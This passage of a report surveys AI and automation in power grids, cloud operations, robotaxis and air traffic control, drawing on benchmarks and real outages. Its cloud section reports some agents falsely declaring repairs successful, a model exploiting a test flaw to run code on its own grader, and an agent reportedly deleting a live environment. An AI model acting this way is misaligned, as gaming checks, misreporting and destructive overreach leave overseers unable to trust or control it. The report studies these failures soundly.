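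The models had more influence on the ranking of dangerous outages, and their rankings differed. Five models named the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named a slightly different set and reported 165%. The researchers had no reference answer to show which was right, and an operator would need to know before spending money to guard against the outage.

One of GridMind's sample logs contains a more basic problem. The solver reported success, but total generation was 3,868 MW and total demand was 4,242 MW. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so a grid with no outside supply could not work with these figures. The agent pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested possible causes, but still described the solution's convergence as good. Jin and colleagues describe a power-balance check that should trigger an automatic recovery, yet here the agent left the investigation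 to the user.

A language model can also choose badly among tools that all work. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers that might fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of failures. The agents had to find the 20 worst pairs while testing no more than 80 in detail.

| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
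|---|---|
| Test pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The language models could have used the best method in the table, because one of their tools ranked the pairs the same way. Qwen3.5's results matched those of another tool, which estimates how power would redistribute after a failure and was a poor guide to the worst pairs. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so it got no credit for most of them. The agents could also redispatch generators to make the failures less severe, but no language model did. A fixed script that did so reduced the average severity by about 8%.

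This counts against the idea that a general-purpose model can contribute the judgement while solvers do the arithmetic, because the models lacked judgement about which tool to trust. The evidence is limited, though, because the test used eight variations of one small grid, GPT-5.5's results varied a lot between them, and the researchers ran three of the four models on their own machines. A newer model, or an agent prompted to compare the tools first, could plausibly do much better.

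### What control rooms use and who approves it

Real control rooms already give conventional solvers a lot of authority. CAISO's software sends power plants instructions for each five-minute interval without waiting for a person to approve each one. Operators can block an instruction or issue their own, for instance when the market model leaves out a local problem.

Language models have a much smaller role. In 2025 CAISO announced a pilot of Genie, a generative-AI product from the software company OATI, to help engineers analyse reports about planned outages. This could save a good deal of reading, but it does not give a language model control of grid equipment. In eGridGPT, a 2024 design for a control-room assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a language model suggests actions, a simulated copy of the grid tests them, and the human operator decides.

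Human approval is practical for these jobs because they allow minutes or days for a decision. GridMind's agents took about 25 to 93 seconds to rank the dangerous outages, which is fast enough for planning but would have been too slow for the 2025 emergency in Spain and Portugal.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on the collapse in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on that report, calls the collapse the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

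Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power, and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it. Power plants can absorb it too.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

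Voltages began rising quickly at 12:32:00. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules at the time, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output instead of adjusting it to the voltage, so cutting output made them absorb less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more over the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

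Spain's shunt reactors illustrate the case for more automation. Operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations indicate a larger reactive-power margin could have prevented the cascade. Automatic switching could have connected more reactors during the nearly one minute between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the Granada trip.

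Such a switch need not involve AI. A device that connects a reactor when the voltage stays above a threshold would work much like a thermostat, although engineers would have to add delays to stop it switching back and forth during oscillations. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation, to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

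But much of the equipment that brought the grid down was already automatic, and each device followed its own settings while together they made things worse. Relays disconnected power plants to protect them from high voltage, and some were set to trip below the legal limits or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation and falling frequency. It could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and disconnecting customers removes some of the load that absorbs reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage further.

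A single controller with a view of the whole grid might have done better by weighing the benefit of damping the oscillations against the resulting rise in voltage, but its model of the grid would probably have been wrong in several important ways. Several large conventional plants met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time. Protection settings differed from the rules. Grid operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. Even after the event, distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, and pv magazine reports that the panel could not explain some of the disconnections because data were missing.

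Engineers can model this kind of collapse once they know what to include. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces it on a standard test grid. But the benchmarks described above would have been poor preparation for it. PowerAgentBench-SS leaves voltage out of its model. In L2RPN the program acts once every five minutes, while the real grid went from the Granada trip to total collapse in about 30 seconds.

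UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon. Some commentators blamed a shortage of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, but the panel found that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. This supports faster voltage control as a remedy, provided that power plants respond as the controller expects.

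Software might have helped to show beforehand that plants would miss their reactive-power targets. Enlit reports that the gap between expected and actual reactive power had appeared in Spain before. A fairly simple program could compare the two for every plant and flag the ones that fell short. To correct the shortfalls, someone has to inspect the plants, change the rules and enforce them. Conventional plants in Spain faced no financial penalty for missing their targets. In the terms used for Ashby's regulator, this was a failure of governing as well as of operating, and a better operator could not have fixed it alone. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, insists that it "did not fail", and the panel was not asked to assign liability.

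Restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about 4:00 the next morning. Crews started some power plants without outside electricity and built small working grids around them, while France and Morocco sent power into Spain. Several of the small grids failed, partly because operators could not control the solar and wind plants connected to them, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone links to some power plants and distribution companies also failed. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice communications and regular joint drills for the people who would restore power after another blackout.

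## Running telecom networks and cloud services

Software controls almost everything in a telecom network or cloud service, so an AI agent with the right permissions could reach nearly every control. People still have to mend cables and replace broken servers. In a cloud data centre, an engineer can restart a thousand programs with one command and can often undo a bad change just as quickly, whereas crews took until the next morning to restore Spain's grid.

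### One incident, step by step

Much of the work is detecting faults, finding their causes, fixing them and confirming that the service has recovered. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical fault, created in a test application by setting an invalid password on a database.

Detection is easy here, because a program that needs the database can't log in and keeps crashing.

Finding the cause is harder. A start-up check shows that the crashing program can reach the database over the network and that only the login fails. This points to a wrong password rather than a memory shortage, even though the program has a low memory limit and running out of memory is a common reason for crashes.

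The fix is to restore the password. Raising the memory limit would achieve nothing.

To confirm recovery, the engineer checks that the program stays up and that users' requests succeed. Restarting the program is also a useful check, because a change made only to the running copy can disappear at the next restart.

The AI agents that Clark and colleagues tested often blamed memory. In one run, the agent brought up the password-setting command several times but still settled on memory as the cause. The researchers found that, throughout their tests, agents seized on the first plausible anomaly and then interpreted later evidence as support for it.

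### TM Forum's levels for telecom networks

Telecom operators have their own scale for how much of this work software does. The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, defines the scale's six levels.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring, while people carry out every changing task |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out a specific repetitive subtask that people set up beforehand |
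| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs a closed loop for particular units, under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain parts of the network, under policies people can reprogram |
| 4 | High autonomy | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Does this for all services and parts of the network, including partners', from ordering to repair |

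At level 4 the software handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution, while people still help set the goal, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). At level 5 the software would also set its own goals, and so begin to govern the network as well as operate it.

Level 4 applies only to "select scenarios". A scenario is one kind of job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. An operator can therefore truthfully claim level 4 while people still run most of its network.

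In June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, and its supplier Ericsson earned the country's first level 4 validation from TM Forum. The validation covers one service, which manages atmospheric ducting on NBN Co's fixed wireless network. Ducting is a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the connection. Ericsson reports that an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, which it can also roll back automatically. The agent does this without people in the "standard operational flow", though that description doesn't specify how often non-standard situations occur.

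By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators, an average of just over two scenarios each. Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted fourteen operators aiming for level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. China Mobile described a level 4 programme in TM Forum's 2024 blueprint, with a "lights-out factory" as its aim, while Telkomsel of Indonesia described a design for level 3.5.

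Figures for whole operators are much lower. In a TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents put themselves at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. An IBM survey found 6% reporting level 4, and its other figures imply another 22% at level 3. The surveys differ somewhat, as one might expect when operators grade themselves.

TM Forum's validations are better evidence than self-grading, but TM Forum is an industry body, so the industry is still checking itself. Outside firms have mostly tracked operators' progress without testing their networks. Van der Lande (2025), in *Autonomous networks*, judged that early attempts at level 4 had "limited success". Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed human review from exception handling. No independent test of a level 4 scenario appears to be public.

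### Benchmarks that plant faults

Benchmarks provide public evidence on how well AI can run cloud services. Researchers start a working application, break it on purpose, and let an AI agent read its logs and measurements and run commands. The application usually runs on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and monitors the many small programs that make up an online service.

Early benchmarks used weak tests of whether a repair had worked. *RIVA* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that covers detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing faults. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench, a similar benchmark, does so if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a script that just keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

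SREGym, their own benchmark, has 90 problems and checks both that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy. A separate language model marks the agent's written diagnosis against a checklist. These were the results when no unrelated disturbances were present:

| Agent and model | Correct cause | Repaired | Both | Both, on new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
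| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The last column covers only 13 problems, which involve faults in hardware or the operating system, or several faults interacting. In one problem, a disk returned intermittent errors. No agent suspected that the hardware was defective in any of the nine runs without added disturbances.

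The new problems also include metastable failures, in which a brief shock pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself. In a hotel-booking application, the researchers made programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. The application was receiving 3,000 requests a second when a brief shortage of processor time slowed it down. Requests timed out, the programs retried them, and the load could in principle grow to 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second. The retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage had passed. In problems like this, agents usually found one of the two interacting causes, but never both.

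Diagnosing a fault and fixing it are fairly separate abilities. Agents in SREGym repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time when they identified the right cause, depending on the agent and the level of disturbance. They still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time after identifying the wrong cause, either by applying a familiar fix to a familiar symptom or by trying again when the first fix failed.

The models tested in SREGym are now several generations old. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 tasks, with stricter rules for success. The service has to perform well for three minutes of fresh traffic after the agent finishes. The repair also has to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not damage data or change anything outside the task's limits.

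GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, averaged over their reasoning settings. With only 20 tasks, the margins of error are too wide to tell which of the two models is better. The best single configuration passed about 64%. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost per trial more than doubled. That small gain could be due to chance.

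In 1,638 trials, agents made every change in the reference solution, but they passed only 59% of those trials. In about half of the trials they failed, they declared success while the service was still not working properly, often because the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for instance by correcting a connection limit and later raising it too far. About 40% of all failures involved a repair that worked at first but did not last.

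Fu and colleagues cite similar results from other benchmarks. In R2Act, 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In DBA-Bench, which covers database faults, specialists safely repaired 93% of cases and the best automated system repaired 18%. The 18% is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 59% because the tasks and models differ, but the DBA-Bench results suggest that skilled people were still well ahead of automated systems when researchers compared them directly.

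### The AWS outage of October 2025

Repair was also the slow part of a real outage that disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated components in its Northern Virginia region interacted to cause the outage. Both were ordinary automation, and AWS does not attribute the failure to AI.

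DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

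1. One Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, begins applying it, and gets badly delayed.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. A second Enactor quickly applies plan 140 everywhere.
3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and overwrites plan 140 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check is now out of date.
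5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now the plan in force, and every address for DynamoDB disappears.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not fix the error it had caused. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October. Engineers had found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

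After DynamoDB recovered, AWS customers still could not start new virtual machines. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease with each server, and the leases had been running out while DynamoDB was unreachable. The software now tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure like the hotel-booking one, and AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. The leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

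New virtual machines then started before their network settings had reached them. An automatic health check tested them too early, so it kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

Finding the cause took 50 minutes, and full recovery took nearly 12 hours after the original fault was gone. An agent that diagnosed faults instantly would have saved less than an hour unless it could also handle the recovery, which involved a failure with no procedure to follow. As in the Iberian blackout, several devices each followed their own rules and together made the problem worse.

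### Press reports of outages involving AI agents

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had contributed to a different AWS outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The agent reportedly had an engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the changes. A senior employee described a second outage involving an AI tool and called both "small but entirely foreseeable".

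Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", which could have occurred with any tool or a manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

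The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. It also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Both parties may have identified a real cause, since it's plausible that a permissions error made the deletion possible and the agent then chose to delete.

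Permissions are also an imperfect safeguard. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 exploited a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the component that graded it. Fu and colleagues blame their own faulty set-up, which omitted required submission criteria, but live systems also have flaws.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including six hours in which customers could not check out (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon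 also said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

If Amazon is right, a person made the change in the March incident after getting bad advice. Only the December report describes an agent operating a live system. Readers cannot tell from these reports whether agents cause more outages than people do, because the reports omit how many changes agents made without trouble.

### What rollback makes possible

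An agent can try things when its actions are easy to undo. The cooling controllers could experiment because the plant could return to its old rules, and in software, going back can take seconds. Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym, can undo a failed repair and try another. It identified the right cause less often than Claude Code running on the same model, but repaired slightly more faults, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the undo mechanism. Stratus made 3.8 attempts on average when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Stratus's repair rate fell to 61%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%.

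One reason rollback can fail is that an agent will not undo a change it wrongly believes has worked. Fu and colleagues tested this with a fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault fixed because its test happened to succeed in the moment before the fault returned.

Restoring old settings also won't remove duplicate records, recover a purchase that a shopper abandoned, or stop a retry storm that has become self-sustaining. If an agent deletes an environment, rolling back means rebuilding it, which can take hours even when all the data survive. The rollback mechanism can fail along with the system, as it did when the Enactors could no longer apply any plan.

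Rollback is therefore a good reason to let an agent restart a program or change a setting without asking, but not to let it delete things. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, that an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority demonstrate recovery and acceptable side effects. AWS was similarly cautious with its conventional automation after the October outage. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the flaw and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

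## Robotaxi fleets and air traffic control

Engineers can often undo a bad software change, but not a collision. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, nevertheless lets AI drive thousands of cars with nobody at the wheel. In air traffic control, people still decide what to tell each aircraft, though software has helped them for decades.

### Waymo's fleet

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company had announced 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities in the spring. Robotaxi companies in California report more detailed figures to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard,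 2026) puts the state's total at 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which is 50% more than a year earlier.

A robotaxi's software steers, brakes and chooses when to pull out, too quickly for anyone to approve each action. The passenger chooses the destination. Waymo and its regulators decide where and under what conditions its cars may drive, and they can tighten or loosen those limits. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and in August the California regulator approved its expansion into Sacramento and San Diego.

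### How the safety comparisons work

Researchers usually compare robotaxis with human drivers by the number of crashes per million miles. The comparison needs care because people often don't report minor crashes and the kinds of crashes differ between city streets and motorways. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 7.1 million miles of the company's driverless driving with human benchmarks, correcting for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. They found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

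Their larger, peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on what gets into a police report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo staff also took part in the insurance research, so neither study is fully independent of the company.

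*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types between human drivers and robotaxis, covering every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal government. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 40 of them at intersections, while robotaxis have 50, with 10 at intersections. The intersection share is 40% for human drivers and 20% for robotaxis, and a researcher can calculate both without knowing how far anyone drove. The shares in the real data differ in the direction expected from Waymo's results, though shares alone cannot show that the total number of crashes fell.

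These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile where they operate, but they are much weaker evidence about deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce less than one death in 56.7 million miles. At that rate, even the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had reached by February 2026 would produce only two or three deaths.

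Per-mile crash rates also overstate the safety of a service whose cars often drive empty. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If a robotaxi has 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, but only 52% of its miles carry a passenger, the reduction per passenger-carrying mile is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.52, or about 62%. This is still a large reduction, and it is the fairer figure for comparison with people driving themselves. Robotaxis may also replace human-driven taxis, which drive empty part of the time too.

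### Remote assistance and other human work

Waymo's cars sometimes stop and request help from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes one kind of request, a "confirmation check", in which the car sends a choice to a person to confirm before acting on it. This is different from driving by remote control, and one worker can help many cars in a shift.

Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 73 an hour and one for every 206 miles driven. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate and the miles driven per car stay the same, a fleet five times as large will make about five times as many stops.

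People also have to clean and repair the cars, update the maps of the service area and collect vehicles that cannot move. Some of this work falls on people Waymo doesn't employ. Liberal.gr reports that San Francisco officials have worried about stuck vehicles that police or firefighters occasionally have to deal with. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to interact with its cars.

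### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

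Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, and Waymo says they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. With so many signals out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Waymo had resumed normal service by Sunday evening.

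A simple example shows why a support team that copes easily on normal days can fail so badly. If 1,000 cars each need help once every 20 hours, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked lorry or a confusing road sign, the team will get 50 requests an hour on average and very rarely more than 75. Five workers who take two minutes per request can answer 150 an hour, which looks like more than enough.

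Suppose a power cut makes every car request help once within the same hour. The five workers answer 150 requests, and 850 cars are still waiting at the end of the hour. Clearing the queue takes another 5 hours and 40 minutes, even if no car sends another request.

This problem is easy to miss as a fleet grows. With 4,000 cars, the average is 200 requests an hour and the total will very rarely exceed 250, so the company needs proportionally less spare capacity for ordinary days. But an event that affects the whole fleet at once still multiplies demand by 20. Waymo says its confirmation protocols dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. In the AWS outage two months earlier, servers that normally renewed their leases at different times similarly all needed to renew at once.

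Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Responding first to the car that has waited longest does little good if another car is blocking it. It may be sensible for each car to stop when it is unsure, but a hundred stopped cars can block a city's fire engines.

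Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency workers. Giving cars this information moves some judgement from people to software, in a situation where Waymo had previously thought a human check worthwhile. The change also deals only with power cuts. A flood or an earthquake could cause a different surge of requests, and if the mobile network failed, cars might not be able to reach support staff. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot judge how much spare capacity it would need.

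### Driverless metros

Driverless metros were running without modern AI long before robotaxis appeared. Lille, in northern France, opened one in 1983. The track is closed to everything else, so the control system mainly has to track where the trains are and keep them far enough apart. A train moving at 20 metres a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. If the system always keeps the train slow enough to stop within the clear track ahead, with a margin to spare, the train will not hit the one in front. Interlocks also keep a train from leaving with its doors open or running over track switches that are not locked in position.

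As with the airport shuttle, barriers mean the software doesn't have to handle most of what a robotaxi encounters on a street. People still supervise the network from a control room, repair it and rescue passengers from stranded trains.

A metro train and a robotaxi can also stop when something goes wrong. Stopping may be inconvenient, and in San Francisco it was harmful, but it gives a person time to help. An airliner has no walled track and cannot stop in mid-air.

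### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers tell pilots which direction, height and speed to fly, and pilots carry out the instructions. The basic safety rule is to keep aircraft separated, which in the training course for new British controllers means at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Trainees must also learn to ensure separation, which is stricter than achieving it. Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other, 60 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots. The gap closes by 15 miles a minute, so they will be within 5 miles of each other in 3 minutes 40 seconds. One is level at 30,000 feet. The other is at 28,000 feet and wants to climb above it. If it climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will reach 31,000 feet in two minutes. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 750 feet a minute, it will be at 30,750 feet when the two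 come within 5 miles, and separation will be lost.

A careful controller therefore clears the second aircraft only to 29,000 feet until the two have passed each other. That instruction stays safe even if the climb is slow, the pilot responds late or the radio fails, but it makes the flight less efficient.

No one person could do this for a whole country, so controllers divide the sky into sectors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 basic sectors around London, which supervisors combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller normally manages each of these, often with a colleague who plans ahead. Before an aircraft crosses a boundary, the two sectors agree where, at what height and at about what time it will cross. The first controller must meet those conditions, then tells the pilot to switch to the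 next controller's radio frequency. A poor solution in one sector can therefore cause a problem in the next.

Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts. But *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) states that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, despite more than 50 years of research. It attributes much of the slow progress to academic studies that simplify the job to suit the researchers' preferred method.

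### Project Bluebird's agents take the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird tries to avoid that mistake. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control. Its researchers used records of more than 20 million flights to build a simulated copy of the airspace around London. The simulator varies how aircraft climb and how quickly pilots respond, so an agent cannot rely on perfect predictions. The simulator can also run up to 200 times faster than real time.

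Carvell and colleagues then gave two agents, Hawk and Falcon, a version of the practical exam that NATS trainees take after a five-month course. Hawk follows rules that the team developed from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each aircraft's planned path. Neither is a language model. Each agent controlled traffic in a fictional sector for three 30-minute runs that were new to it. NATS instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor made the final judgement.

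| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both agents failed. The exam was also easier for them in one respect, because they sent instructions directly to the simulator instead of talking to pilots. Carvell and colleagues compared the agents with the standard expected of beginners, who would still need much more training before handling real traffic. They don't report testing the agents directly against qualified controllers.

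In the runs that the assessor's comments describe, neither agent let aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety because they had not ensured that the aircraft would stay separated. For Hawk, the assessor noted six such failures and one unsafe instruction. An ordinary benchmark that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. Waymo can measure safety by counting crashes because minor ones are common enough, but air traffic control needs to catch dangerous habits long before they cause an accident.

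Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gives a more favourable reading in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, saying that for one agent "the real issue was processing power". The team had limited how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. More computing power could well improve its planning, but it would probably not fix instructions that leave separation to chance, since people first have to define "ensured" in rules or as a numerical goal. Hawk improved between January and August because developers did this sort of work, rewriting its logic in response to the instructors' comments.

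### Plans for live traffic

Bluebird planned a shadow trial for 2026 as its next step. As Karp and Iannotta describe it in *Aerospace America*, an agent would receive live data from the London control centre and send instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its choices with those of the controllers on duty. The data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect a real flight. In an earlier test on recorded traffic, an agent handled one sector over London while human controllers handled the one above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but that is the project's own description and comes without scores.

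Bluebird does not appear to have published any results from a shadow trial by November 2026. By then its researchers were describing a more modest role for the agents. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes agents that propose instructions for controllers to assess, and tests ways of showing controllers the reasons for those instructions. NATS has already put the simulator to practical use, assessing applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 on a platform based on it (NATS, 2026).

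A controller who only supervises an agent would get less of the practice needed to notice its mistakes or take over from it. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms. They found that controllers learn from experience when a tool is likely to be wrong, and compare it with other tools when in doubt. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified for their sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on work.

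AI4REALNET, the EU project behind the 2026 grid challenge, uses the simulators BlueSky for aircraft and Flatland for trains. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, by September 2025 the project had developed reinforcement-learning agents for railways, an optimisation tool that helps people redraw airspace sectors, and 62 measures for judging AI across power, rail and air networks. The summary gives no scores for air or rail and mentions no live trial, so it doesn't show how well AI performs in either.

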